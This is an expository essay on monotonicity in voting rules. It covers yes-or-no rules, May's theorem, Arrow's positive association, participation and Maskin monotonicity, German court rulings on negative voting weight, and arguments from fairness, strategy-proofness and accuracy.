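# Monotonicity in Voting Rules: Why More Support Should Not Defeat a Proposal, and Which Violations Can Be Tolerated

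## Yes-or-no voting rules and what counts as support

A voting rule is a procedure that turns a group's votes into one decision. One of the most basic requirements in social choice theory, the study of such procedures, is monotonicity, which means that extra support for an option should never make it lose. Simple majority voting meets this requirement, but several election methods in public use do not. It is also possible to write rules for passing laws under which one more yes vote defeats a bill.

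The requirement is easiest to study in a vote on a single proposal, which the group can only accept or reject. Rejection leaves the status quo in force. Taylor and Zwicker (2000), in *Simple Games*, have a bill in mind, but a shareholders' motion or a constitutional amendment has the same form.

### A rule as a function

The voters are numbered 1 to n, and N is the set of all of them. Suppose everyone votes either for or against the proposal. Then a profile, the full list of who votes which way, carries the same information as the set S of voters who vote for the proposal. Voting theorists call any such set a coalition, even though its members need not have agreed on anything. A yes-or-no rule is a function f that assigns 1 or 0 to every coalition. If exactly the members of S support the proposal, f(S) = 1 means the group accepts it and f(S) = 0 means the group rejects it. Two sets of instructions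 that always lead to the same outcome count as one rule, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

Three voters can form eight coalitions. Under simple majority the outcomes are these:

| Supporters (S) | Opponents | f(S) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | reject |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0 | reject |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0 | reject |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0 | reject |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | accept |
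| 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | accept |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| 1, 2, 3 | nobody | 1 | accept |

Changing any entry in the f(S) column gives a different rule, so there are 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no rules for three voters and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 for four. Most are of no practical interest. For example, the three-voter rule that accepts a proposal if and only if exactly one voter supports it is impractical, but it is a good test case for definitions.

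A coalition S is winning if f(S) = 1 and losing if f(S) = 0. The textbook chapter *One Person, One Vote?* instead defines a winning coalition as one that can force a motion to pass. If extra votes never hurt a proposal, the same coalitions are winning under both definitions. The definitions differ under the exactly-one-supporter rule. The coalition {1} is winning under the first definition because the group accepts when only voter 1 is in favour, but it is not winning under the second because voter 2 can defeat the proposal by voting for it.

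A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that loses if one or more of its members leave. In a five-member committee under simple majority, these are the coalitions of exactly three. *The Topology of Simple Games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) likewise requires every smaller coalition inside a minimal one to be losing. Checking departures one at a time is enough for a monotone rule, but not for a three-voter rule that accepts with one or three supporters and rejects with none or two. Under that rule, the full group loses if one member leaves but wins if two leave.

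The winning coalitions of a monotone rule are exactly those that contain a minimal winning coalition, so listing the minimal ones is enough to specify the rule. Without monotonicity, different rules can have the same list. With three voters, for example, "accept with exactly one supporter" and "accept with at least one supporter" both have the minimal winning coalitions {1}, {2} and {3}.

Much of the literature avoids this complication by definition. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, gave the name "simple games" to games in which each coalition either wins outright or is powerless, and Valentiner and Volić include monotonicity in their definition of a simple game. A study of rules that break monotonicity must start from the wider class of all functions f, which Gafni (2025) considers alongside the monotone class in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*.

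Requiring everyone to vote yes or no also keeps the meaning of "more support" unambiguous. Fishburn (1973), in *The Theory of Social Choice*, distinguishes two ways of counting a special majority: as a share of all voters, which gives an abstention the same effect as a no vote, or as a share of the votes cast. With nine voters and a rule requiring more than two thirds of the votes cast, a proposal fails if six vote in favour and three against, since six is exactly two thirds of nine. If one supporter and one opponent abstain instead, it passes by five votes to two. The proposal passes with fewer supporters only because an opponent also abstained, so this does not violate monotonicity. When abstentions and no votes have different effects, the set of supporters alone does not determine the outcome.

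### Proper, null-preserving, anonymous, neutral

A coalition is winning if a proposal passes when exactly its members support it. A rule is proper if a coalition and the remaining voters are never both winning. Simple majority is proper, because the two groups cannot both contain more than half of the voters. A rule that accepts whenever at least one voter is in favour is not proper, since with three voters both {1} and {2, 3} are winning. According to *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018), the two camps can then take turns changing the status quo. Voter 1 passes a law, voters 2 and 3 repeal it, and voter 1 passes it again. If a rule is both proper and monotone, any two winning coalitions share a member, but this may fail if the rule is proper and not monotone. For example, the rule that accepts when exactly one of three voters is in favour is proper, because any two voters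 together lose, yet the winning coalitions {1} and {2} share no member.

A rule is null-preserving if it rejects a proposal that nobody supports, so that f(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the coalition with no members. Simple majority has this property, as does almost every rule anyone would propose. One exception is "imposed acceptance", which *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) defines as accepting the proposal whatever the votes are. Another is the rule Gafni calls an anti-dictatorship, under which the group always does the opposite of what one fixed voter wants. If everyone opposes a proposal, that voter does too, so it passes.

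A voting rule is anonymous if the outcome depends on how many people support the proposal and not on who they are. Simple majority is anonymous. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen 2009) gives the example of a majority vote that is not anonymous because voter 1's ballot counts twice. If there are three voters and ties go to the status quo, nothing passes without voter 1's consent, because voters 2 and 3 together can only tie with voter 1.

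A neutral rule treats accepting and rejecting alike. If every voter switches sides, the outcome switches too, or in symbols f(N∖S) = 1 − f(S), where N∖S is everyone outside S. Simple majority among three voters is neutral, as the table confirms. Unanimity is not: with three voters {1, 2} loses, and {3} loses as well. Every neutral rule is proper, but unanimity is a proper rule that is not neutral. (Gafni's word for a neutral rule is "decisive", and game theorists often say "constant-sum".)

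Anonymity and neutrality go back to May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. May proved that, with ties allowed as a third outcome, simple majority is the only rule that satisfies both conditions and a requirement on how the outcome responds to changed votes. If ties are not allowed, no rule can satisfy both conditions when the number of voters is even. For example, if four voters split two against two, anonymity and neutrality leave no way to pick a side. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, describes the usual solutions. Letting the status quo win ties gives up neutrality, and giving the chair a casting vote gives up anonymity.

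### The standard rules

Simple majority accepts a proposal when more than half of the voters are in favour. A supermajority rule requires some larger fixed share, and unanimity requires everyone. These rules are all anonymous, and *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) describes each by a single number s, the number of votes a change needs. An amendment to the US Constitution needs ratification by three quarters of the states, so s is 38 out of 50. The US Senate needs 67 of 100 votes to change its own rules.

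Under a weighted majority rule, each voter has a weight, and the group accepts a proposal when its supporters' combined weight exceeds a threshold of at least half the total. In the US Electoral College, an example in *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025), the voters are the states, the weights are their electoral votes, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Because the threshold is at least half, a weighted majority rule is always proper.

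Weights can be a poor guide to who has influence. The textbook chapter has a company with three shareholders, Doug with 101 votes, Nicholas with 97 and Elisabeth with 2. The exercise there uses quotas of 101, 103 and 105, and the same arithmetic covers every whole number from 101 to 200:

| Votes needed | Minimal winning coalitions | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | {Doug} | dictatorship |
| 102–103 | {Doug, Nicholas}, {Doug, Elisabeth} | quasi-dictatorship |
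| 104–198 | {Doug, Nicholas} | quasi-dictatorship with a list of one |
| 199–200 | {Doug, Nicholas, Elisabeth} | unanimity |

In a dictatorship the outcome follows the vote of one fixed voter. In a quasi-dictatorship one fixed voter must agree, and so must at least one voter from a fixed list. At a quota of 103, Elisabeth's 2 shares give her as much influence as Nicholas's 97 give him, since either of them can supply the second vote that Doug needs. At a quota of 105, Elisabeth has no influence. A quasi-dictatorship can exist in a group of any size. For n voters, Gafni's construction gives one voter weight n and everyone else weight 1, and accepts a proposal when the total weight in favor exceeds n. The others have a combined weight of n − 1, so they cannot pass a proposal without the voter with weight n.

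Another such rule is majority voting within a fixed trio, with no say for anyone else in the group. Gafni calls it a 3-oligarchy. It is neutral but not anonymous, and it can be hard to recognize from the voting weights. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) gives an example with weights 47, 46, 5 and 2 and a quota of 51. The minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, so the voter with 5 has as much influence as the voter with 47, and the voter with 2 has none.

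Gafni shows that the trio and the quasi-dictatorship are the only proper monotone rules whose minimal winning coalitions are all pairs, which is a reason to list them among the standard rules. In a proper rule, any two of these pairs must overlap, because two disjoint coalitions cannot both win. Pairs that all overlap one another either share a member, who is then a quasi-dictator, or form a triangle on three voters, which is the trio. For three voters, Gafni counts 11 weighted majority rules, all covered by the names already introduced: three dictatorships, six quasi-dictatorships (three with a list of two, three with a list of one), simple majority and unanimity.

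Some sensible voting rules cannot be expressed with weights. An amendment to the Canadian Constitution needs at least seven of the ten provinces, and those provinces must hold at least half the population. Using the 2016 census shares in the textbook chapter, Ontario and the six smallest provinces form a winning coalition with about 52% of the population. Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta and four small provinces form another. If the first coalition trades Ontario for Quebec and Alberta, it has eight provinces but only 48% of the population, while the second has only six provinces, so both lose. This could not happen under a weighted rule, because a trade leaves the two coalitions' combined weight unchanged, so if both reached the quota before the trade, they cannot both fall short afterwards. The definitions above therefore use coalitions rather than weights.

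### Why a rule for changing laws may favour the status quo

Neutrality is hard to argue against in a choice between two candidates, the setting of Athanasoglou (2026), because it should make no difference which candidate has which name. But a proposal and the status quo differ in more than name, because the status quo is already in force and stays so if the group does nothing. Gafni therefore declines to impose neutrality. Gafni has in mind a society's laws and the current state of a smart contract, a program on a blockchain through which some online organisations run their votes. Unanimity makes sense as a rule in both cases, and neutrality would exclude it.

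Whether the lean is justified is a separate question, and Goodin and List treat it as the only question about familiar supermajority rules. Few people object to it in criminal trials, where the presumption of innocence deliberately makes conviction hard. Libertarians want a similar presumption against new taxes, which is more controversial. The standard complaint is that the default option may be arbitrary. It can win with far less support than the rule demands of its rival, and a federation such as the European Union may have no single status quo to protect, because the law differs between member states.

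Goodin and List instead propose requiring the same special majority for both options and declaring a tie if neither reaches it. This restores neutrality but allows ties in which one side has more votes than the other. They prove that such ties are unavoidable under any rule that treats the options alike and gives minorities a veto. For ordinary legislation, the symmetrical rule seems to change less than one might expect, since the old law stays in force after a tie unless a court or a lower level of government steps in.

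If a voting rule is not neutral, its properties depend on which option is called the proposal. Valentiner and Volić use the example of the American jury, whose procedure is the same whichever option is the proposal. If the proposal is to convict, the rule is unanimity, which is proper. If the proposal is to acquit, and anything short of a unanimous conviction counts as acquittal, one juror is enough to pass it, so the rule is not proper. In what follows, the proposal is always the change, and rejecting it leaves things as they are.

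### One proposal or several candidates

In a yes-or-no vote, anyone who stops opposing a proposal supports it, so a voter can increase support only by switching from no to yes. With three or more options, voters typically rank them, and the rule picks a winner from the rankings. Members who can amend a bill as well as reject it already have at least three options.

With more than two options, majority votes between pairs may not identify a winner. Suppose a third of the voters rank x above y above z, a third y above z above x, and a third z above x above y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x. Hansen discusses Arrow's objection to May that knowing the group's choice from every pair does not settle its choice from all three. Reasonable methods can also disagree about the same ballots. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the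 voters rank x first, y second and z last. The other 66% put x last and split evenly over whether y or z should come first. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, elects x, although y would beat either rival in a two-way majority vote.

"More support for x" now has to mean that some voters move x up their rankings, and each move takes x past a particular rival. If a voter changes the ranking z, y, x to z, x, y, the plurality count stays the same, but x gains a vote against y in a two-way comparison and none against z.

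## The monotonicity axiom and the conditions often confused with it

For a vote on a single proposal, let f(S) = 1 mean that the proposal passes when S is the set of its supporters. The rule f is monotone if, whenever f(S) = 1 and S ⊆ T (every member of S also belongs to T), f(T) = 1. So if a proposal passes with some set of supporters, it still passes when other voters join them.

Monotonicity compares a coalition only with larger ones that contain it. A dictatorship of voter 1 accepts with {1} and rejects with the larger coalition {2, 3}, but it is still monotone because every coalition that contains voter 1 wins. Monotonicity also implies that if T loses, every coalition inside T loses too, so changing a yes vote to no can never get a rejected proposal accepted.

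To check whether a rule is monotone, it is enough to compare coalitions that differ by one voter, because supporters can join one at a time. With three voters there are 12 such pairs, and the rule is non-monotone if the smaller coalition wins and the larger one loses in any of them. For example, the rule that accepts with exactly one supporter is non-monotone because {1} wins and {1, 2} loses. There are 20 monotone rules among the 256 possible for three voters, and 168 among the 65,536 possible for four.

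Monotonicity does not require votes to have any effect. Imposed acceptance, for example, is monotone. It is also the only monotone rule that is not null-preserving, because if a proposal passes with no supporters, monotonicity requires it to pass whichever voters support it. Similarly, a monotone rule that ever accepts anything must accept a proposal that everyone supports.

### Raising a candidate on ranked ballots

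When voters rank three or more candidates, a voting rule is monotone if a winning candidate x still wins after some voters move x up their rankings without changing the order of the other candidates. The mathematician Douglas Woodall named this condition mono-raise, according to Electowiki's *Monotonicity*. Núñez and Sanver (2017), in *Revisiting the connection between the no-show paradox and monotonicity*, define it for one changed ballot at a time. The two definitions are equivalent because any larger change is a series of single ones.

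Monotonicity applies only when the other candidates keep their order. If a voter changes the ranking z, x, y to x, z, y, only x has risen. If the voter changes it to x, y, z instead, y has also passed z, so the condition does not apply. If x then lost to y, the cause could be y's gain rather than x's.

The condition also doesn't restrict what happens when a losing candidate rises. Suppose that under plurality voting four voters put x first and three put y first, so x wins. Two of x's voters now move z to the top. The count becomes 2 for x, 3 for y and 2 for z, and y wins. Extra support for z has changed the winner from x to y, but plurality voting is still monotone, because moving the winner up on a ballot can only add to the winner's first places or leave the count unchanged. Runoff elections violate the condition, because a rise for the winner can change which rival reaches the final round.

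With only two candidates, the ranked condition becomes the yes-or-no condition.

### Arrow's positive association

An early version of the axiom, called positive association, appears in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (Arrow, 1950), the paper that introduced Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The paper studies rules that turn voters' rankings into a ranking for the whole group, rather than just a winner. Under positive association, if the group ranks x above y, it must still do so after x rises or keeps its place in every voter's ranking and nothing else changes. Arrow's reason is that the rule should describe social "welfare" and not "illfare".

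Positive association implies monotonicity, since a candidate whom the group ranks above every rival stays there when voters move that candidate up their ballots. But it also protects lower-ranked candidates, so some monotone rules violate it. One contrived example gives first place to the candidate with the most first-place votes and then lists the others from the fewest votes to the most. Suppose six voters put z first, two put y first and one puts x first, so the group's ranking is z, x, y. Two of z's voters, who rank the candidates z, x, y, now move x to the top. The counts become four for z, three for x and two for y, and the group's ranking becomes z, y, x. Candidate x gained votes but fell below y, which violates positive association. The rule is still monotone, because its winner is always the plurality winner.

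Arrow also requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y. If no voter is indifferent, this condition turns each pair of candidates into a yes-or-no vote, in which the supporters of x are the voters who prefer x to y. Positive association then amounts to the monotonicity of that vote, giving a vote for an option what Arrow calls "the usual effect" of making its adoption surer.

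Arrow's impossibility proof includes a ranked version of the point about unanimous support. Arrow assumes that no result is fixed in advance, so the group prefers x to y under some set of rankings. If every voter then moves x to the top of their ballot, positive association implies that the group still prefers x to y. By independence, the group therefore prefers x to y whenever every voter does.

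### Positive responsiveness and May's theorem

Arrow's condition allows the group's ranking to stay the same when x gains support. Two years later, May proposed a stronger condition, positive responsiveness, for choices between two options, x and y. Each voter can support x, support y or be indifferent, and the group can choose x, choose y or declare a tie. If the result is a tie or a win for x, and one voter then switches from y to indifference, from indifference to x, or from y to x while nobody else changes, x must win.

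The symmetrical special majority that Goodin and List propose is monotone but not positively responsive. Suppose nine people vote between x and y, and the result is a tie unless one option gets seven votes. If x leads five votes to four, the result is a tie, and it is still a tie if one of y's supporters switches to x. This is consistent with monotonicity, which requires only that the extra vote not hurt x, but it violates positive responsiveness, which requires the extra vote to break the tie in x's favor. The two conditions are equivalent for rules that never declare ties.

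May's theorem has four conditions, which Hansen sets out in symbols:

- The rule gives exactly one result for every combination of votes. (May calls this "decisive", which is Gafni's word for neutral.)
- The rule is anonymous.
- The rule is neutral.
- The rule is positively responsive.

The theorem is that simple majority decision is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Under this rule, the option with more votes wins, and equal numbers of votes give a tie.

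It is easy to check that simple majority meets these conditions. For the other direction, take any rule that meets them. By anonymity and the first condition, the result depends only on the numbers of votes for x, for y and for neither. Suppose the two sides are equal and x wins. If every voter switches sides, neutrality requires y to win. But the numbers are unchanged, so x must still win, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a win for y, so equal sides always tie.

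Now suppose x has one vote more than y. If one of x's supporters became indifferent, the sides would be equal and the result would be a tie. Restoring that vote moves one voter towards x, so by positive responsiveness x wins. Repeating this step shows that x wins with any larger lead. By neutrality, y wins whenever y has more votes.

May's theorem has a simpler version for yes-or-no rules, which have no ties. Weisstein's *May's Theorem* describes simple majority as the only procedure that is anonymous, dual (another word for neutral) and monotonic. Anonymity makes the outcome depend only on the number of supporters. Monotonicity then makes the rule a quota, because if some number of supporters is enough, so is any larger number. With five voters, neutrality requires that exactly one of the numbers 2 and 3 be enough, since two supporters face three opponents, so the quota is 3. Any anonymous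 and neutral rule without ties requires an odd number of voters.

With three voters it is possible to list every rule that survives when one of these conditions goes:

| Conditions kept | Rules that meet them |
|---|---|
| neutral, monotone | simple majority; the dictatorships of voters 1, 2 and 3 |
| anonymous, monotone | simple majority; unanimity; accept with at least one supporter; always accept; never accept |
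| anonymous, neutral | simple majority; minority rule; accept with one or three supporters; accept with none or two |

Minority rule accepts a proposal if fewer than half of the voters support it. It is anonymous and neutral, yet with three voters {1} wins and {1, 2} loses. Anonymity and neutrality make a rule treat voters equally and options equally, but they don't prevent added support from defeating a proposal. Also requiring the rule to be null-preserving does not fix this. That excludes minority rule, under which a proposal passes when nobody supports it, but still allows the rule that accepts with exactly one or three supporters.

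Hansen gives a counterexample for each of May's original conditions, with ties allowed. Without the first condition, a group could adopt both options when the votes are equal. Without anonymity, one voter's ballot could count twice. Without neutrality, x could need more than twice as many votes as y to win. Without positive responsiveness, the group could choose an option only when everyone votes for it and declare a tie otherwise.

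This last rule is monotone as well as anonymous and neutral, so when ties are possible, ordinary monotonicity is too weak to single out simple majority. Someone who prefers a symmetrical special majority can therefore answer May by rejecting positive responsiveness, without accepting that extra support may hurt an option.

The uniqueness also holds only when there are two options. Hansen quotes Arrow's point that with more options, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting and rank-order voting, which gives each option points for its place on each ballot.

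### Participation and the voter who stays at home

Monotonicity applies when some voters change their ballots and the set of voters stays the same, whereas participation applies when a voter is added. Participation requires that the added voter never prefer the result they would have got by staying at home. Fishburn and Brams drew attention to violations of participation in 1983 and called them the no-show paradox.

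A quorum can cause a vote against a motion to help it pass, even when there are only two options. Suppose ten people may vote, and a motion passes if at least five of them take part and more than half of those are in favour. With four votes in favour and none against, the motion fails for lack of a quorum. If one opponent also votes, the motion passes by four votes to one, so the opponent would have done better by not taking part. But as long as the same people vote, switching a no to a yes never hurts the motion.

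With two options, participation implies monotonicity, as Núñez and Sanver prove. Suppose x wins when a certain voter votes for y. If that voter had stayed home, x would still have won, because otherwise voting for y would have turned a win for y into a win for x, which participation rules out. If the voter now returns and votes for x, participation guarantees that x wins. So x still wins after the voter switches from y to x, as monotonicity requires.

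The converse fails. In Núñez and Sanver's counterexample, x needs at least half the votes to win when the number of voters is even, but every vote when it is odd. For any fixed number of voters, extra support for x never hurts x. But if three people vote and two of them support x, y wins. If one of those two stays home, the vote is tied and x wins.

Núñez and Sanver show that a monotone rule for two options satisfies participation if it is homogeneous, meaning that copying every ballot the same number of times never changes the result. Their counterexample is not homogeneous, since x loses with two votes out of three but wins with four out of six.

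With three or more candidates, neither monotonicity nor participation implies the other. Núñez and Sanver adapt a rule from Campbell and Kelly that satisfies participation but is not monotone. The rule singles out one candidate, x, and puts the voters in a fixed order. It ignores every ballot that ranks x last. If no ballots remain, x wins. Otherwise, the favourite of the first remaining voter wins. Suppose a single voter ranks the candidates a, b, x. The rule ignores the ballot and x wins. If the voter raises x to give a, x, b, the ballot counts and a wins, so raising x makes it lose. But no voter can do better by abstaining, because a ballot with x last has no effect, and any other ballot either has no effect or elects the voter's favourite.

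Conversely, the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate with the most wins in two-way majority comparisons, is monotone but violates participation. It always elects the Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival in such comparisons, if there is one. Moulin (1988) proved in *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox* that no rule with this property satisfies participation in general. His proof needs at least four candidates and 25 voters. According to Núñez and Sanver, Brandt and colleagues later used a computer to show that the conflict starts at exactly 12 voters.

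Monotonicity and participation both affect whether voters can safely cast an honest ballot, but a rule can fail participation without ever making a candidate lose because voters ranked that candidate higher.

### Maskin monotonicity

The economist Eric Maskin introduced a much stronger condition with a confusingly similar name in a 1977 working paper. It requires that if x wins, x must still win after voters reorder the other candidates in any way, provided that no candidate moves from below x to above x on any ballot.

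Plurality voting fails Maskin monotonicity. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 34 rank x, y, z, 33 rank y, z, x, and 33 rank z, y, x. Plurality voting elects x. If the last group changes its ranking to y, z, x, then y has 66 first places and wins. Nobody has lowered x relative to any rival, so Maskin monotonicity requires x to win. Ordinary monotonicity does not apply, because x has not risen and y and z have changed places.

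With two options there are no other candidates to reorder, so the two conditions coincide, and simple majority satisfies both. With more options, Maskin monotonicity is much harder to satisfy. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) explain in *Implementation Theory* that if voters may submit any strict ranking and at least three options can win, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy it and always pick a single winner. Amorós (2008), in *Unequivocal Majority and Maskin-Monotonicity*, shows that no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can satisfy it, even if the rule may choose several options in other cases.

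The condition comes from the problem of designing a game whose Nash equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes that a given rule recommends, not from the evaluation of elections. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own action. Suppose an equilibrium leads to x, and the players' preferences then change without any option overtaking x for anyone. Nobody has gained a reason to act differently, so x is still an equilibrium outcome and the rule must still recommend it. Maskin (1999) proved a partial converse in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*. With three or more people, a suitable game exists if the rule satisfies the condition and gives no one a veto, meaning that it recommends any option that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first.

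Austen-Smith and Banks used a similarly broad test in an impossibility result about electoral systems. Electowiki objects to calling this test monotonicity, because it would count a change from a, b, c, d, x to d, c, x, b, a as support for x, although the voter has also rearranged the other four options.

A rule can satisfy Maskin monotonicity without a dictator if it may select several options at once. Amorós constructs one that drops an option only when a large enough group of voters prefers the same rival to it. With 100 voters and three options, the group must have at least 67 members. In the example above, 67 voters prefer y to z, so the rule drops z and selects both x and y. It still selects both after the last group has moved y to the top, because only 66 voters prefer y to x. The drawback is that x remains selected although almost two thirds of the voters put it last. Amorós proves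 that no rule satisfying Maskin monotonicity can use a lower threshold to guarantee that an option is the only one chosen. With 100 voters, the lowest possible threshold is 67 votes for three options and 76 for four.

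## Why more support should not defeat a proposal

The arguments for monotonicity concern fairness, incentives and accuracy. For votes on a single proposal, the claim about incentives is a theorem. The other two arguments depend on premises that people can reasonably dispute, and accuracy sometimes favours a non-monotone rule.

### Fairness

Under the three-voter rule that accepts a proposal when exactly one voter supports it, a proposal that only voter 1 supports passes, but it fails if voter 2 supports it too. Voter 2 therefore helps the proposal more by opposing it than by supporting it.

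The fairness argument has two premises. The first is that voting for a proposal is how a person tells the group that they support it. The second is that a person's support may count for little or nothing, but should never count against the proposal. Every non-monotone rule violates the second premise, because in at least one profile a single extra vote in favour turns acceptance into rejection. The argument does not rule out rules that ignore people, such as a dictatorship, because the ignored voters' support has no effect on the outcome.

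Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has made a version of this argument part of constitutional law. Under the old rules for allocating seats in the Bundestag, the national parliament, extra votes for a party could cost it a seat, an effect known as negative voting weight. The court ruled in *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act* (2008) that every vote must be able to help the party it is cast for. It accepts that some votes achieve nothing, as in majority elections, but not that a vote may either help or harm the voter's own aim. It found that the effect violated the equality and directness of elections, since voters could not tell whether they were helping or hurting their party.

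The complaint applies even to rules that treat all voters alike, such as the three-voter rule that accepts a proposal with one or three supporters. Under this rule, a voter's support gets the proposal accepted if neither or both of the others support it, but gets it rejected if exactly one of them does. No voter can therefore reliably help a proposal by voting for it. The court's point about directness applies here better than its point about equality.

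The best objection is that the meaning of a mark on a ballot is only a convention. If the rule is public, voters can learn what each mark does and vote accordingly. Suppose a committee of three uses simple majority but always counts voter 3's ballot in reverse. If voter 3 knows this and wants a proposal to pass, voter 3 marks "against" and has as much influence as the other two.

The objection works for ballots that a rule always reverses, but it gives a group no reason to use such a rule. Swapping the labels on voter 3's ballot turns the rule into simple majority, which produces the same outcomes and does not penalise a voter who hasn't read the instructions. The objection fails when the effect of a mark depends on the other ballots. Under the rule that accepts with one or three supporters, no relabelling helps, because voters would need to know how the others were voting to tell which mark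 served their purpose, and they cannot know this in a secret ballot.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the opposite defence, that nobody can exploit the effect because nobody can foresee when a vote will backfire. It did so when it struck down the replacement electoral law, which still allowed the effect. According to *New procedure for allocating delegates' seats in the German Bundestag unconstitutional* (2012), unpredictability is no excuse, because arbitrary results already make the competition for votes look paradoxical. The court would tolerate the effect only in rare and unavoidable cases.

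The same court later divided over how much voters must be able to learn about a rule. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional* (2023) reports that five judges upheld a seat allocation law that most citizens could not understand just by reading it. They thought it enough that voters could get reliable information elsewhere about the general effect of their votes. Three judges dissented, arguing that the law itself must let voters foresee what their votes may do. The majority also found no significant negative voting weight, because extra votes could turn one of a party's surplus constituency seats into an ordinary one but would not change the party's total. Monotonicity likewise allows extra support to have no effect but not to do harm.

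### Incentives

A voting rule rewards dishonesty if a voter can sometimes get the outcome they want by voting against their real preference but not by voting honestly. Economists call a rule strategy-proof, or incentive-compatible, if it never does this. For a vote on a single proposal, a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is monotone.

To prove this, assume that every voter either wants the proposal to pass or wants it to fail. Pick any voter i, and let R be the set of other voters who vote for the proposal. Voter i can choose between two outcomes: f(R) by voting against, and f(R ∪ {i}) by voting for. There are four possibilities:

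| If voter i votes against | If voter i votes for | Effect of the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| reject | reject | none |
| accept | accept | none |
| reject | accept | counts as marked |
| accept | reject | counts in reverse |

Suppose first that the rule is monotone. The last row then never occurs, because adding voter i to the winning coalition R cannot make it lose. In the first two rows, voter i's ballot does not change the result. In the third row, the proposal passes exactly when voter i votes for it, so an honest ballot produces the result the voter wants. Voting honestly is therefore always at least as good as voting dishonestly.

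Now suppose the rule is not monotone. Because supporters can join one at a time, some winning coalition R loses when a single voter i joins it. If i wants the proposal to pass and, among the other voters, exactly the members of R vote for it, then the proposal fails if i votes for it and passes if i votes against it. So i does better by voting dishonestly, which completes the proof.

The proof does not assume that the other voters are honest. R is the set of people who vote for the proposal, whatever they think of it, so under a monotone rule a voter can decide how to vote without guessing what others want or whether they are voting strategically.

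Groups cannot gain from lying either. If a group changes its votes and every member prefers the new outcome, they all want the same outcome. Suppose they want the proposal to pass. Their honest votes were all in favour, so they can lie only by voting against. That shrinks the coalition of supporters, and under a monotone rule a smaller coalition cannot win where the larger one lost. The same argument works in reverse for a group that wants the proposal to fail.

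In *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference*, Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020) credit the characterisation for a finite set of voters to Larsson and Svensson. The characterisation becomes more complicated when voters may be indifferent, because a single list of winning coalitions no longer describes every strategy-proof rule. For example, a group could put its members in a fixed order and let the first one with a preference decide. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but who decides depends on who has a preference.

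The theorem excludes bad rules but does not identify a good one. A rule that always accepts is strategy-proof because no ballot matters, and a dictatorship is also strategy-proof. Gafni characterizes the non-constant strategy-proof rules as the monotone rules that follow every unanimous vote. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that simple majority is the only strategy-proof rule for an odd number of voters that is also anonymous and neutral, since strategy-proofness can replace monotonicity in May's theorem.

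Some rules that violate monotonicity give voters a reason to vote dishonestly even when they know nothing about how others will vote. Take the rule that accepts a proposal with exactly one supporter out of three, and suppose each of the other two voters is equally likely to vote either way. A voter who wants the proposal to pass succeeds with probability 1/4 by voting for it, since both of the others must then oppose it, and with probability 1/2 by voting against it, since exactly one of the others must then support it. If all three voters want the proposal and reason this way, they all vote against it and it fails. It also fails if they all vote honestly. When a rule violates monotonicity in only one unlikely profile, honesty may still be the best choice, because voters rarely know how others will vote and a lie that helps in one profile may backfire in another.

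Austen-Smith and Banks (1991), in *Monotonicity in Electoral Systems*, are even more sceptical. They model voting, the selection of a legislature and the legislature's choice of policy as one system, and argue that monotonicity is a "nonissue" because either every system is monotonic or none is, depending on how one assumes people behave. Their conclusion concerns parliamentary elections, where voters may have several parties to choose from and must anticipate later bargaining. It applies much less to a yes-or-no vote, where the theorem largely settles how people who care only about the outcome should behave. Under a monotone rule, they can safely vote honestly. This is less simple when the proposal is to replace the voting rule itself, because voters' preferences then depend on what they expect from future votes.

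### Accuracy

Fairness and incentives both matter when voters want different things, but a group may share a goal and disagree only about whether a proposal would achieve it. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), by Nitzan and Paroush, gives the example of a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. In such a group, a vote in favour is evidence that the proposal would achieve the goal, and it seems odd for more evidence in favour to make the group reject it.

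The argument relies on four assumptions:

- The proposal is either right or wrong, and everyone wants the group to decide correctly.
- Before the vote, the two possibilities are equally likely, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.
- Each voter i has a known probability pᵢ of voting correctly, whether the proposal is right or wrong.
- The voters' errors are independent.

Consider a voter who is right 60% of the time. A vote in favour from this voter is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the proposal is right as if it is wrong. In general, a vote in favour multiplies the odds that the proposal is right by p/(1 − p), and a vote against divides the odds by the same number. Because the errors are independent, the group can multiply these factors together. The odds start at one to one, so the group should accept if the product is greater than 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a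 sum, so each voter gets a weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)),

and the group accepts if its supporters' weights add up to more than its opponents' weights. No other rule is right more often.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, prove the same theorem and then discover that engineers already knew it from pattern recognition. In one of their examples, two members of a group of five are right 90% of the time and the other three are right 60% of the time. Letting one of the best two decide gives 90% accuracy, while simple majority gives 87.7%. The best rule, which is right 92.7% of the time, follows the best two when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

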